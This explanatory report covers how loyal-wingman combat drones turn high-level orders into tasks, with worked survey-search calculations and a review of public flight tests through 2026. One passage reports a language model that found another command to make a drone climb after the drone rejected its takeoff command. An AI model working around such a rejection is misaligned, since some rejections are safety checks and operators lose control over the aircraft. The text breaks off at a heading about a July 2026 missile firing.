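The mission software hands actions such as "fly the racetrack" over to the flight software. *Bridging Reactive and Control Architectural Layers for Cooperative Missions* describes a version of this handover for mixed groups of robots, using a shared set of adjustable tasks, such as fly-to, scan-area and land, that each type of robot carries out in its own way. The planner can then assign a helicopter and a jet to scan the same area without a model of how either one turns.

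### Monitoring and replanning

While the wingmen patrol, the software compares the plan's assumptions with what is happening. Small differences need no new plan. If a headwind slows wingman A, its flight software adds power and the patrol continues. But if B's radar fails, B can no longer carry out "radar watch", and the planner has to find another method or hold a new auction in which B bids very low. If nothing works, the software can only alert the pilot or fall back on a stored routine.

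Replanning too readily also causes problems. Two wingmen that hold a new auction after every small change in fuel could spend the patrol swapping sectors, so designers usually require a new plan to be clearly better before the aircraft adopt it. Merlin Labs, a company that automates aircraft, is working with the Air Force on ways for military aircraft to detect faults, recover from failures and adapt to changed missions, according to Flying's *Air Force Taps Merlin to Refine Aircraft Autonomy*.

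### Four meanings of "inferring" a sub-task

People often say that a wingman "infers" what it has to do from a short order. This can describe four different mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What the designer fixed in advance | What the machine adds |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding a prepared play | The sub-tasks, their order and the adjustable settings | Details such as the exact position of each racetrack |
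| Searching for a new plan | The available actions, their preconditions and their effects | A combination of actions that nobody wrote down |
| Applying a learned policy | The inputs, the possible outputs and the training | A response to each situation, based on patterns from training |
| Translating plain speech with a language model | The task vocabulary, the instructions to the model and the checks on its output | An interpretation of the speaker's words |

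A play is a prepared plan template that a human can call by name and adjust with a few parameters. For example, a pilot might call "barrier patrol", draw the patrol area and set the duration to forty minutes. Testers can try every play in advance, and pilots can learn what each one does. But a play can't help with a situation its designer didn't anticipate. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Autonomy Stack*, Thomas Jimenez of the drone-equipment company uAvionix contrasts older drones, which might have "40 programmed missions", with newer ones that he says understand a goal. His company has a commercial interest in this contrast, and a drone with 40 good plays may be more useful than one that usually, but not always, interprets its goal correctly.

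A search planner starts from a goal instead of a template and looks for any sequence of actions that leads there from the current situation. It might find that B should climb and relay A's reports over a mountain ridge, even though no play includes a relay. It can do this only if an engineer has listed "relay" as an action and modelled how ridges block radio. HTN planning falls between templates and search. With one method for each task it expands a play, but with many methods it can find combinations that no engineer considered.

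A drone that flies by a learned policy may have no list of sub-tasks. Training produces a function, usually a neural network, that turns sensor data into the next action. A wingman flying this way might turn towards an intruder to improve its radar view. The pilot would call that "identifying the contact", but the software contains no such step. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reviews a recent family of these models, which turn images and a written instruction into movements. A learned policy can cope with situations that are hard to write rules for, but its actions are harder to explain in a debrief because there is no tree to trace them through.

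A language model can act as a translator or as a planner. In *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026), the model only translates. Speech recognition transcribes what the operator said, then a small language model corrects words misheard as similar-sounding ones and converts the result into a fixed command format, such as GOTO or INSPECT with a target. A sentence with two requests becomes two tasks. Ordinary, predictable software then controls the drones, which keeps the uncertainty of speech recognition out of the control system.

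*OrbitTAMP* (2026), which plans spacecraft manoeuvres, applies a stricter version. It instructs the model to leave blank anything the operator did not specify, and a separate program checks the completed form and returns any errors to the model for correction. Given the patrol order, such a system would leave the time blank, and the time would then have to come from a default or from asking the pilot.

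In other systems, the model writes the steps itself. According to the 2026 review of vision-language-action models, a model given a description of a drone's commands can turn "survey the perimeter at 20 m" into waypoints without special training. But free-form program code takes a long time to generate, so TypeFly, one of the systems in the review, restricts the model to a small language of commands such as take off, move and rotate, which cuts the time to under half a second. Both approaches are common. *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (2025) found that about 34 per cent of the projects it studied used language models to interpret commands, and about 39 per cent used them to reason and plan for a single drone.

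*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) tested the planning role on real aircraft. Six language models each received one plain-language message telling a small drone to take off, choose a direction by rolling an imaginary die, move one metre that way and land. All six commanded the aircraft. On one flight, the drone was already armed and at low altitude when the model took over, and the drone rejected the takeoff command. The model checked the flight mode and used a different command to make it climb.

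Nobody had written that step in advance, so it was the model's own addition. But the task was tiny, and operators adjusted the rest of the message during the day to suit conditions. An armed wingman that found its own way around a rejected command would also worry people, because some rejections are safety checks.

None of the four mechanisms necessarily gives the software the reason for the order. Armed forces express that reason as commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state that guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits. For example, the pilot may want the station held to protect a tanker. If the tanker moves 100 kilometres east, a human wingman would ask whether to follow it, but software that has only a goal, an area, a time and some limits would keep guarding the original station.

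In *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming*, Prem Maben, Jena and colleagues (2026) divide an operator's thinking into levels, from why to what to how. Their platform for search-and-rescue experiments records what operators look at, decide and do at each level. The model for estimating intent from these records is still under development.

### The interface between mission software and aircraft

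The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), the government-owned standard that all CCA suppliers must follow, defines how mission software connects to an aircraft. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), the aircraft manufacturer supplies the flight software and installs another company's mission software on top of it. When a human orders a take-off, the mission software passes the command across the interface to the flight software, which controls the aircraft during take-off.

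Keeping mission software separate from safety-critical software is meant to save time on safety checks. According to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*, the service can update mission software without affecting an aircraft's airworthiness because the safety-critical software doesn't change. Smith (2026) reported in *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* that the Air Force made the standard public in late July 2026.

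How long a software swap takes depends on what is being swapped. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* promises that mission software can move between aircraft in hours instead of months. An official quoted by Military Embedded Systems said that replacing a human-machine interface in the laboratory used to take four months and now takes under five hours. But Ben Bradley of Shield AI told Air & Space Forces Magazine that connecting his company's software to a new type of aircraft takes weeks. Both can be true if the first connection is slow and later changes are quick.

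The best public evidence that the interface works is a flight on 24 February 2026, when a YFQ-44A switched from one company's mission software to another's without landing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. The switch also matters for procurement, because the Air Force may buy licences from any of its six competing software companies even after it chooses a main supplier, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026).

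A-GRA standardises how the autonomy software connects to the aircraft but not how the software behaves. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the Air Force unit that experiments with these aircraft, noted that the competing products differ and that some are better than others. Two wingmen of the same type could therefore carry out the patrol order differently if they ran different software, so a pilot would need to know which software each was running.

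### What is public about Hivemind, Sidekick and Lattice

Shield AI's Hivemind flew first in the February switch. *Beyond the Airframe* (Bradley, 2026) claims that Hivemind "understands commander intent", adapts, and keeps working when the data link fails, but does not explain how. Shield AI also says that Hivemind has run on more than 20 types of vehicle and can reroute around no-fly zones. Hivemind has flown a General Atomics Avenger, but in March 2026 Bradley described its work on General Atomics' newer wingman as simulation.

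Collins Aerospace has said less about its Sidekick software. General Atomics claims that Sidekick carried out a ground operator's commands on a YFQ-42A for more than four hours "with high accuracy", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026). The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026) adds that the operator switched the software on from a ground console and sent commands directly to the aircraft. Collins hasn't said whether these were specific commands, such as "turn to heading 090", or broader ones, such as "hold this station", so it's unclear how much Sidekick had to work out for itself.

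Lattice is Anduril's own mission software. In UK Defence Journal's *YFQ-44A tests dual autonomy stacks in flight*, Anduril says Hivemind completed a set of test tasks on the February flight and Lattice then repeated them. An Air Force official confirmed the switch from Hivemind to Lattice, but the claim that both completed the same tasks comes from Anduril.

The Air Force said Hivemind and Sidekick both "performed as expected" in their first flights. Jensen compared this stage to training a student pilot, checking, for example, whether the software can stay in its airspace and avoid other aircraft. The CCA programme also has a public project with a conversational AI assistant, but MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Human-AI mission debrief enters Air Force through ARCADE* describes it as a tool for discussing flights afterwards, not for giving orders.

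For all three products, the list of orders a pilot can give is undisclosed, as are the planning method, the number of prepared plays, the role of learned policies, and the rules for replanning or asking the pilot. Any of them might handle the patrol order with an HTN planner and a behaviour tree, or with something quite different, and the demonstrations would look much the same to an observer.

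## What does the drone decide when it is told to survey an area?

Suppose a fighter pilot draws a box 60 km by 40 km on a tablet and tells a wingman to "survey this box and report vehicles". The box, the aircraft, the sensor and the threats in this example are invented, but the formulas are standard. The order leaves at least nine questions open:

- Which way should the search tracks run?
- How far apart should they be?
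- How high should the wingman fly?
- Should it use radar or a camera?
- If a second wingman is free, which aircraft searches which part?
- What counts as a vehicle?
- When is an unclear object worth a second look?
- Should the wingman report each vehicle at once or wait?
- When should it leave?

Task decomposition produces sub-tasks such as "fly track 3", but the software still needs numbers for them. Some follow from geometry, while others depend on the pilot's or commander's priorities, which aren't in the order.

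### Calculating the tracks

Coverage path planning is the problem of finding a route from which a sensor can see every part of an area. Over an empty rectangle, the aircraft usually flies back and forth along parallel tracks, as if mowing a lawn.

Assume that the wingman flies at 200 m/s and that its sensor detects everything in a strip 10 km wide, 5 km on either side. If the tracks were 10 km apart, the strips would not overlap, and a small navigation error would leave a gap. A spacing of 8 km gives an overlap of 2 km, and n tracks then cover a width of 8(n − 1) + 10 km. Four tracks cover 34 km, which is too little for the 40 km side of the box, and five cover 42 km. Five tracks of 60 km total 300 km, which takes 1,500 seconds, or 25 minutes.

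The wingman also has to turn round four times. The radius of a level turn is r = v² / (g tan φ), where v is the speed, g is 9.81 m/s² and φ is the bank angle. At 200 m/s and 45 degrees of bank, tan φ is 1, so r = 200² / 9.81, or about 4.1 km. Each half-circle is 12.8 km long and takes 64 seconds, so the four turns add a little over four minutes. The turn is about 8.2 km across, so the wingman comes out almost exactly on the next track. At 30 degrees of bank the turn would be 14 km across, and the wingman would overshoot the track and have to come back.

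Tracks along the short side are 40 km long. Seven would cover only 58 of the 60 km, so the wingman needs eight tracks and seven turns. The table compares this plan with the first one and shows the effect of adding a second wingman. It leaves out wind and the flight to the box.

| Plan | Tracks for the busier aircraft | Straight flight (min) | Turns (min) | Total (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wingman, long tracks | 5 × 60 km | 25.0 | 4.3 | 29.3 |
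| One wingman, short tracks | 8 × 40 km | 26.7 | 7.5 | 34.1 |
| Two wingmen, long tracks | 3 × 60 km | 15.0 | 2.1 | 17.1 |
| Two wingmen, short tracks | 4 × 40 km | 13.3 | 3.2 | 16.5 |

Long tracks are clearly better for one wingman because they need fewer turns. For two, the eight short tracks are slightly better because they can be split evenly, unlike the five long ones. The difference is only about half a minute, and a moderate wind could reverse it. Even so, the software should choose the track direction and the division of work together, because the best direction can depend on the number of wingmen.

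Calculation helps even more with irregular areas. *AUSLUN* (2026) simulated a hovering drone that searches an area of sea by sweeping its sensor from side to side. Limiting each sweep to the part inside the search area cut the planned scan time by 10.9 to 55.6 per cent compared with sweeping a fixed sector, while still covering the whole area.

### What a random patrol would find

Parallel tracks are predictable, and an enemy who sees the first two can guess the third. A wingman that wandered about the box at random would be harder to predict but would miss some vehicles. Search theory gives an estimate of how many. According to *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026), the theory began in the US Navy's anti-submarine research group during the Second World War. Koopman's formula, from that work, gives the chance that a random search finds a target:

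P = 1 − exp(−wvt / A)

Here w is the width of the strip the sensor sees, v is the speed, t is the time and A is the area. In 25 minutes the wingman sweeps 10 km × 0.2 km/s × 1,500 s = 3,000 km², which is 1.25 times the area of the box. A random patrol's chance of finding the vehicle is therefore 1 − exp(−1.25), or about 71 per cent. Parallel tracks would find it with certainty in 29 minutes, including turns. A random patrol would have a 77 per cent chance in that time and would need an hour to reach 95 per cent.

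*Modeling a Random Search* (Shubert, 1975) lists the three assumptions behind the formula: the target is equally likely to be anywhere in the area, different parts of the searcher's path are located independently of one another, and the sensor always detects a target within w/2 of the path and never beyond that.

The formula follows from these. The 300 km path consists of 30 pieces of 10 km. Each piece sweeps 100 km², or 1/24 of the box, so it has a 23/24 chance of missing the vehicle. The chance that all 30 pieces miss is (23/24)³⁰, or about 28 per cent. As the pieces get shorter, this chance approaches exp(−1.25), or about 29 per cent.

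Shubert objected to the second assumption. Each piece of a real flight path starts where the last one ended, so nearby pieces can't be independent. He instead modelled the path as a continuous random walk along a line, which might represent a narrow strait. The average time to find the target grew roughly with the square of the strait's length, whereas Koopman's formula implies that it grows in proportion to the length. An aircraft that followed a continuous random path could therefore do worse than 71 per cent.

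The third assumption flatters the parallel tracks. Real sensors see less well towards the edge of the strip. Forrest (1975), in *Some Notes on Search, Detection and Localization Modeling*, works out the case of a sensor whose detection rate falls with the cube of the distance. For a large number of long parallel tracks with spacing s, the chance of detection is

P = 2Φ(√(π/2) × w/s) − 1

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and w is now the width of a perfect strip that would find as many targets. With w at 10 km and s at 8 km, the result is 88 per cent. Five tracks are rather few for this formula, so the figure is approximate. A random search of the same length still finds 71 per cent by Koopman's formula, so the advantage of parallel tracks falls from 29 percentage points to about 17.

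Both calculations also assume that the vehicle stays still. The wingman may fly past neighbouring points on two tracks up to 11 minutes apart, and a lorry at 60 km/h covers 11 km in that time. The lorry could easily drive from an unsearched strip into one that the wingman has already searched.

The first assumption also fails if planners know something about where vehicles go. Suppose that roads run through a quarter of the box and the vehicle has an 80 per cent chance of being in that quarter. Forrest gives a method for dividing a limited random search between such regions. Here, it puts about 62 per cent of the 25 minutes into the road quarter, which raises the overall chance of detection from 71 to 86 per cent. But the chance of finding a vehicle away from the roads falls from 71 to 47 per cent. This plan is therefore worse if the pilot is mainly worried about a missile launcher hidden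 in a wood, despite its higher overall chance of detection.

### Adding a radar, cloud and a possible vehicle

Suppose intelligence reports place a hostile air-defence radar at the centre of the box, with missiles that reach 10 km. Three of the five tracks pass within their range. The wingman would fly 44 km inside it, which would take nearly four minutes.

Bending the tracks round the edge of the circle adds only about 13 km, or just over a minute. The sensor covers 5 km inwards from the edge, so it misses a disc with a radius of 5 km, which is at least 79 km², or 3 per cent of the box.

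Geometry is enough for every decision up to this point, but not for deciding whether the wingman should fly in to photograph the missing 3 per cent. If flying in carried a one in ten chance of losing a $30 million aircraft, the average cost would be $3 million. The value of the missing pictures depends on the purpose of the survey. Pictures of empty farmland are worth very little, but a survey meant to find the lorries that supply the radar may need the missing 3 per cent, because the lorries are probably parked close to the radar.

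The wingman faces a similar choice when cloud blocks its camera. It could switch to radar, which sees through cloud, but a radar picture may not distinguish a lorry from a tractor, and the radar's transmissions help an enemy find the wingman. Or it could descend below the cloud. If the sensor has a fixed field of view, halving the height halves the width of the strip. The wingman would then need ten tracks 4 km apart, which take 50 minutes, not counting turns, and more weapons on the ground could reach it.

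Halfway through the survey, the sensor picks up a shape that may be a vehicle. Circling once for a second look takes only about two minutes at 45 degrees of bank, but ten circles would add 21 minutes to a 29-minute survey. *Integrated Exploration-Aware UAV Route Optimization and Path Planning* (2026) describes a planner that treats earlier reports as uncertain regions of interest instead of confirmed targets, and updates its estimate of risk across the whole area during the flight. Such a planner could return to the shape later if the detour fitted the rest of the route.

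A second aircraft makes the choice easier. Broz (2022), in *Human-UAV Collaborative Search with Concurrent Flights and Re-Tasking*, built a system in which one small drone surveys from high up, a person marks points of interest on its pictures, and a second drone inspects them from low down while the first keeps flying. Broz also describes earlier software by Ray and colleagues that learns which points a user wants to check. It suggests similar places across the map and adjusts its suggestions as the user accepts or rejects them. The user's preferences therefore determine what is worth a second look, which seems right.

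Detection theory shows exactly where such a preference enters the calculation. One of the rules in Forrest's notes, the Bayes criterion, chooses whichever decision has the lower expected cost. In this case, it means reporting the shape if the evidence is at least K times as likely to come from a vehicle as from something else, where

K = (extra cost of a false report / extra cost of a missed vehicle) × (1 − p) / p

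and p is the chance, before looking at the evidence, that such a shape is a vehicle. Take p as one in five. If both mistakes are equally bad, K is 4 and the software needs fairly strong evidence. If missing a vehicle is eight times as bad as a false report, K is 0.5, and the software should report the shape even when the evidence points slightly the other way. The software can do this sum instantly, but a human has to supply the "eight".

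Under the Neyman-Pearson criterion, another rule from the same notes, planners set a maximum rate of false alarms before take-off, and the software detects as many vehicles as it can within that rate. They set this limit instead of assigning a number to how bad each kind of mistake is.

### Planning when the threats are uncertain

In the invented survey, the intelligence on the radar's position and range was correct. Researchers have recently studied what to do when losses are likely or the threats are unclear. All the results below come from simulations.

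*Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems* (Gaiewski, Vecherin and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey that must see every part of an area without any radio links. The aircraft have to carry their data home, so if one is lost, its data is lost too. The method starts from a map that gives the chance of losing an aircraft in each small square. It finds the smallest set of viewing points that covers the whole map, nine in this case, and then the safest path between each pair. The chance of surviving a route is the product of the chances of surviving each square along it.

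The study compared three ways of using the aircraft. With three aircraft, the results were:

| Strategy | What has to come home | Chance of a complete survey |
|---|---|---|
| Each aircraft covers a different part | All three aircraft | 68% |
| Each aircraft covers everything, by different routes | Any one aircraft | 98% |
| Each covers a part, and survivors fly the missing routes | Data from every part, over several flights | 98% |

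Splitting the area was the strategy least likely to succeed, although it is the natural way to save time. Its chance of success fell as more aircraft were added, because all of them had to return. The third strategy lost fewer aircraft than the second, but it assumes that survivors can take off again almost immediately and that the enemy doesn't learn from the first attempt. A pilot waiting for the pictures might not have time for a second flight.

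Most of the danger in the split survey came from one viewing point. The safest path from the base to that point succeeded 86 per cent of the time, compared with at least 98 per cent for every other point. The two aircraft that avoided it had about a 93 per cent chance of both returning. A commander who could accept an incomplete survey would probably leave that point out, but the study defined success as seeing everything.

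The method also depends on numbers that a user chooses. In the experiments, viewing points could have at most a 1 per cent chance of loss, and the target for a complete survey was 99 per cent. When every aircraft was sent everywhere, it took four to reach that target, or five or six when Gaiewski and colleagues randomly changed the risk in each square by up to two percentage points.

*Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (Choi and Li, 2026) drops the assumption of an accurate threat map. Its simulated CCA watches a set of locations, each with an unknown type of threat from a known list. The aircraft alternates between sensing and moving, and at first it plans for the worst threat on the list. After each observation, it updates the probability of each type at that location and removes types that have become very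 unlikely. It regularly replans against the remaining types.

The first experiment had 12 locations and three types of threat. The table gives averages over 100 runs. An "exposure" means a threat detected or otherwise compromised the aircraft.

| Planner | Information gathered | Exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive: rules out threats as it learns | 5,882 | 39 |
| Best guess: plans for the likeliest threat | 6,780 | 241 |
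| Fixed worst case: never rules anything out | 1,487 | 90 |

The cautious planner that never learned had more exposures than the adaptive one. In this simulation, the sensing method that suited a given threat was both more informative and safer, so learning improved both information and safety. Choi and Li acknowledge that their set-up favours planners that identify the threats. A second experiment used less regular threat models, longer runs, a lower immediate penalty for exposure and higher penalties for its lasting effects. The gap was much smaller there, with 77 exposures for the adaptive planner, 109 for the best-guess planner and 88 for the fixed worst-case planner.

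The best-guess planner still gathered the most information in both experiments. In the first, it gained 898 more units than the adaptive planner but led to 202 more exposures, or about 4.5 extra units per extra exposure. On those figures alone, a commander who would give up less than 4.5 units of information to avoid an exposure would prefer the best-guess planner. Choi and Li set the immediate penalty at 50, which makes the adaptive planner clearly better. That value is reasonable for an aircraft that has to survive, but they chose it rather than deriving it from the experiments.

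The method needs many observations. The list of plausible threats shrank mostly over the first 500 steps, while a wingman on parallel tracks passes each place once or twice. The method therefore seems better suited to watching the same area for hours than to the single survey in this example. Another weakness is that it assumes the real threat is on the list.

The purpose of a survey can also change which parts of the box matter. *UGV-Conditioned Multi-UAV Informative Planning on a Shared Exposure Belief* (Oerlemans, Shi and Popović, 2026) describes simulated drones that scout for a ground vehicle crossing unknown threats. The drones looked mainly at uncertain places near the vehicle's current route, and the vehicle changed its route as they found threats. This reduced the vehicle's exposure by 38 per cent compared with replanning from terrain information, and the drones' coordination method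 cut redundant coverage from 38.8 to 3.7 per cent. If the pilot wanted the vehicle survey to protect a convoy, five tracks over the whole box would be a poor plan.

### Sorting the decisions

The table sorts the decisions in the example by what determines them. Preset limits are usually human preferences too, but planners set them before take-off.

| Decision | Settled by | In the example |
|---|---|---|
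| Track direction | Calculation | Long side for one wingman, short side for two |
| Track spacing | Calculation | 8 km, given the strip width and a 2 km overlap |
| Division of work | Calculation | Four short tracks each |
| Route round the radar | Calculation | About 13 km of extra flying |
| Height | Preset limit | The lowest height that planners allow, which also limits the detail |
| Use of radar | Preset limit | Whether the wingman may transmit |
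| What counts as a vehicle | Preset limit | A list of types, with or without tractors |
| When to leave | Preset limit | The fuel reserve or the end of the survey |
| Whether to enter the danger circle | Human preference | Risk to the aircraft against the last 3 per cent of the box |
| Where to look hardest when time is short | Human preference | A better average against vehicles that avoid the roads |
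| When to take a second look | Human preference | Two minutes each time against a surer identification |
| When to report an unclear shape | Human preference | False reports against missed vehicles |

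## What have loyal wingmen done on high-level orders in flight tests?

A one-line survey order leaves a wingman with a dozen decisions to make. Flight tests are the best public evidence of which decisions of this kind real aircraft have made. To learn much from a test, a reader needs to know what order the human gave, which decisions the software made and which the human kept, which parts were simulated, and who reported the test. Few announcements include all of this.

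### Early flights, and why dogfighting is a different skill

The Air Force's Skyborg software first flew in April 2021, on a small jet drone in Florida. It followed navigation commands and kept the aircraft within map boundaries and flight limits. These are mostly flight autonomy tasks. Two months later, the software flew the larger Avenger at Edwards Air Force Base in California.

The best-known test of the following years was a series of mock dogfights in 2023. The Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had machine-learning software fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA did not say who won, but it said the safety pilots on board the X-62A never had to take over during the dogfights.

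Winning a dogfight takes different abilities from carrying out a high-level order. In a dogfight, the goal is fixed: get into a firing position before the other aircraft does. The software chooses how hard to turn or climb many times a second, and the result is fairly easy to score. The X-62A's software never had to decide whether to fight. A wingman defending a patrol station has to judge whether an approaching aircraft is worth leaving the station for, how far to chase it, and who covers the gap in the meantime.

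In a task tree, "dogfight" would be one primitive task near the bottom. Software could be superb at dogfighting but unable to decide when to start, and a wingman that chooses its sub-tasks very well could still maneuver poorly. The relevant tests are therefore those in which someone gave an aircraft a goal and left it some choice about how to reach it.

### Two target drones defend a patrol station

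The clearest order in the public accounts went to two target drones rather than purpose-built wingmen. On 11 December 2025, the US Navy used Shield AI's Hivemind software to fly two BQM-177As off the coast of California. These small jets normally simulate enemy missiles and aircraft in naval training. According to NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026), a statement from the command that buys the Navy's aircraft, a virtual F/A-18 fighter led the mission and directed the drones to defend designated patrol stations. When two simulated enemy aircraft tried to move in, the drones responded "according to their mission tasking".

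"Defend these stations" is a high-level order because it gives a goal and a place but no steps. The software had to respond when the enemy approached, and possibly had to decide which drone should go and when it should return. NAVAIR doesn't describe these choices. Its account is consistent with either a single prepared play, such as "if an aircraft enters the area, fly towards it", or a planner that compared several responses. It is also unclear whether the drones kept the enemy out.

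The Navy was unusually open in saying that the drones really flew but the fighter and the enemy were simulated. A simulated aircraft gives no radar echo, so the software must have received the enemy's position as data. The test therefore didn't include detecting and identifying the enemy, which would be a large part of the job over a real sea with airliners crossing it.

Veronica Wesson, who leads special projects in the Navy's mission-planning office, said this was the first time her team had flown a "fully autonomous aircraft" on a mission beyond the visual range of its remote-control operator. "Fully autonomous" is a little odd for an aircraft that still had a remote-control operator. Her team had worked for 16 months to reach this flight. An earlier flight in August had tested only the control laws and basic behaviours.

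### One radar operator and three Ghost Bats

A loyal wingman can also take orders from aircraft other than fighters. In June 2025 an operator on an Australian E-7A Wedgetail, an airliner converted into a flying radar station, directed two Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bats and a simulated third. Kadidal, in *Ghost Bat works with Wedgetail to destroy airborne target*, reports that the drones flew a mission against an airborne target and practised flying ahead of crewed aircraft to protect them. The statements Kadidal quotes don't mention the destruction reported in the headline.

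This is good evidence that one person can give orders to several of these aircraft, but weaker evidence that a fighter pilot could, because a Wedgetail operator sits at a console and doesn't have to fly. Boeing and the Australian defence department left out the wording of the orders, so the operator might have said "protect us from that aircraft" or might have sent each Ghost Bat to a series of points.

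The trial was part of a longer series that Boeing and the Royal Australian Air Force declared complete in September 2025. According to Janes, Boeing said the series finished four months early and validated five operational requirements, including autonomous behaviours and mission execution. The announcement gave no pass marks for these requirements, so it is hard to tell how much the validation shows.

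### Orders from an F-22

American tests have concentrated on the F-22, the first fighter the Air Force plans to pair with its CCAs. The first of three flights, on 21 October 2025, used the Avenger (now called the MQ-20) as a stand-in for a CCA. The F-22 pilot directed it from a tablet over a Nevada range. Smith reports in *Lockheed Demonstrates F-22 Control of Airborne Drone* that the pilot gave it tasks in real time and took it through "a specific mission profile", which suggests that the team had planned the sequence beforehand.

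FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight* credited the flight to the Air Force, but an Air Force spokesperson said in Military Times' *F-22 Raptor pairs with Avenger drone in combat flight test* (2025) that industry had conducted the test, and called it a proof of concept. The radio link may well have been the hardest part. FlightGlobal explains that the F-22 has older communications equipment than the F-35 and transmits very little to stay hidden, which has made it difficult to connect even with other crewed aircraft.

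The second flight, in February 2026 at Edwards, was closer to a mission. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*, which draws on General Atomics' announcement, reports that the MQ-20 flew combat air patrols, changed its waypoints and handled simulated threats for the pilot. These orders differ considerably in level. Changing a waypoint sets part of the route and leaves the drone little to work out, while an order to patrol lets it decide the turns, the timing and perhaps how to use its radar. David Alexander, who runs General Atomics' aircraft business, said that the software had used the drone's sensors "to make independent decisions", but he did not say which ones. They could be anything from adjusting a turn to choosing a target.

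A pairing of the MQ-20 with an F-35, announced in spring 2026, extended this work to a second fighter. Without a description of the messages, a pairing shows only that two aircraft can exchange them.

The third F-22 flight, in October 2026, was the first with a CCA prototype. The pilot directed one YFQ-44A. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes the pilot as its "quarterback", the American football player who calls the play. The onboard software interpreted the pilot's directives and carried them out in real time, performing what ExecutiveGov calls dynamic manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Six Air Force organisations took part, including the F-22 programme office, a test squadron and the unit that experiments with CCAs. The Air Force plans to use the data for software integration and further tests.

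Of the American flights, this one seems closest to the idea of a loyal wingman, with a fighter pilot in the air and a purpose-built drone that received broad orders instead of being steered. But the Air Force withheld most of the information needed to judge it, including the manoeuvres, the simulated tasks and the software, according to Airforce Technology. "Escort me and deal with anything that approaches" is a high-level directive, but a press officer might also use that term for "fly to point B and simulate a shot at target 2", which leaves the drone far less to decide.

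A few weeks later, Shield AI identified the software as its own product, Hivemind, and said that Hivemind had carried out the F-22 pilot's directives (Defense Daily, *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*).

At the same time, Shield AI claimed another first, a formation flight by CCAs. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that on 26 October 2026 Hivemind flew several CCAs in formation and had them practise tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. If the drones divided the work among themselves, this would be the first public example of CCA prototypes doing so, but each drone could also have followed a part that engineers assigned before take-off. UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time* notes that the company did not say how many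 aircraft took part or of which type. Shield AI did say that it wants the Air Force to be able to fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. That would make testing much faster, but earlier results may no longer apply after an update.

### Two software tests in February 2026

A YFQ-42A flew for four hours with Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software and "executed precise commands" from a ground operator, according to Military Times (2026). "Precise" may only be praise for the software, but it suggests narrow orders that left Sidekick little to decide. The flight is better evidence of a reliable connection between Sidekick and the aircraft than of mission autonomy. A faulty connection would have had plenty of time to fail in four hours.

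The February flight on which a YFQ-44A switched from Hivemind to Lattice had the best design of any of these tests, because both products did the same tasks on the same aircraft in nearly the same conditions. MilitaryLeak (2026), repeating Anduril's announcement, reports that the tasks came from test cards, which a test team writes before a flight. The design suits a comparison of the two products, but neither company has published scores.

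It is also unclear what the cards contained. Shield AI said at the time that Hivemind had handled updates during the mission and shown "initial operational behaviors" (Taylor, 2026, *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI*). Two weeks later, Shield AI (2026) wrote that Hivemind had completed every test objective and "demonstrated full mission autonomy". The first description is probably more accurate, because the Air Force was then still checking basics such as whether the software could keep the aircraft inside its airspace.

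### Missile firings

Four types of loyal wingman have now fired a missile, and these firings get more attention than any other tests of the aircraft. Accounts of them give more detail about human control than accounts of the F-22 flights do, presumably because people ask about it.

#### The MQ-28, December 2025

The Australian firing is the best documented. According to Air Data News, an MQ-28, a Wedgetail and an F/A-18F Super Hornet fighter took off from separate places and met in the air. An operator on the Wedgetail controlled the drone and held authority over the engagement. The Aviationist's *Boeing’s MQ-28A Ghost Bat Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM at Target Drone* (2025) reports that the Super Hornet identified and tracked the target and sent the targeting data to the MQ-28, which then fired an AIM-120 missile. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) confirms that the missile destroyed its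 target, a Phoenix jet drone, over the Woomera range in South Australia.

As described above, a human crew found and identified the target with its own radar, and another human decided whether to attack. The MQ-28 flew with the fighter, received the data and launched the missile when told. These tasks were useful but only part of the attack, so Boeing (2025) was generous in saying that the mission showed "autonomous end-to-end combat capabilities".

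This test also produced one of the very few figures on human input. FlightGlobal's *MQ-28A nailed AMRAAM shot with minimal human input* reports that humans gave the drone four commands. A remote pilot would need to give far more. The result would be more impressive if one of the four was "protect the Wedgetail" than if they were "take off", "join the fighter", "accept this target" and "fire", because in the second case the humans made every important decision.

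#### The Kizilelma, late 2025

Slightly earlier, Turkey's Kizilelma launched two Turkish-made Gökdoğan missiles, one of them at a physical target drone (Trevithick, 2026, *YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*). Trevithick describes the aircraft and the weapon but not the orders. The firing is evidence that the Kizilelma can guide a missile to a target, but it doesn't show how much of the work its software did.

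#### The YFQ-44A, July 2026

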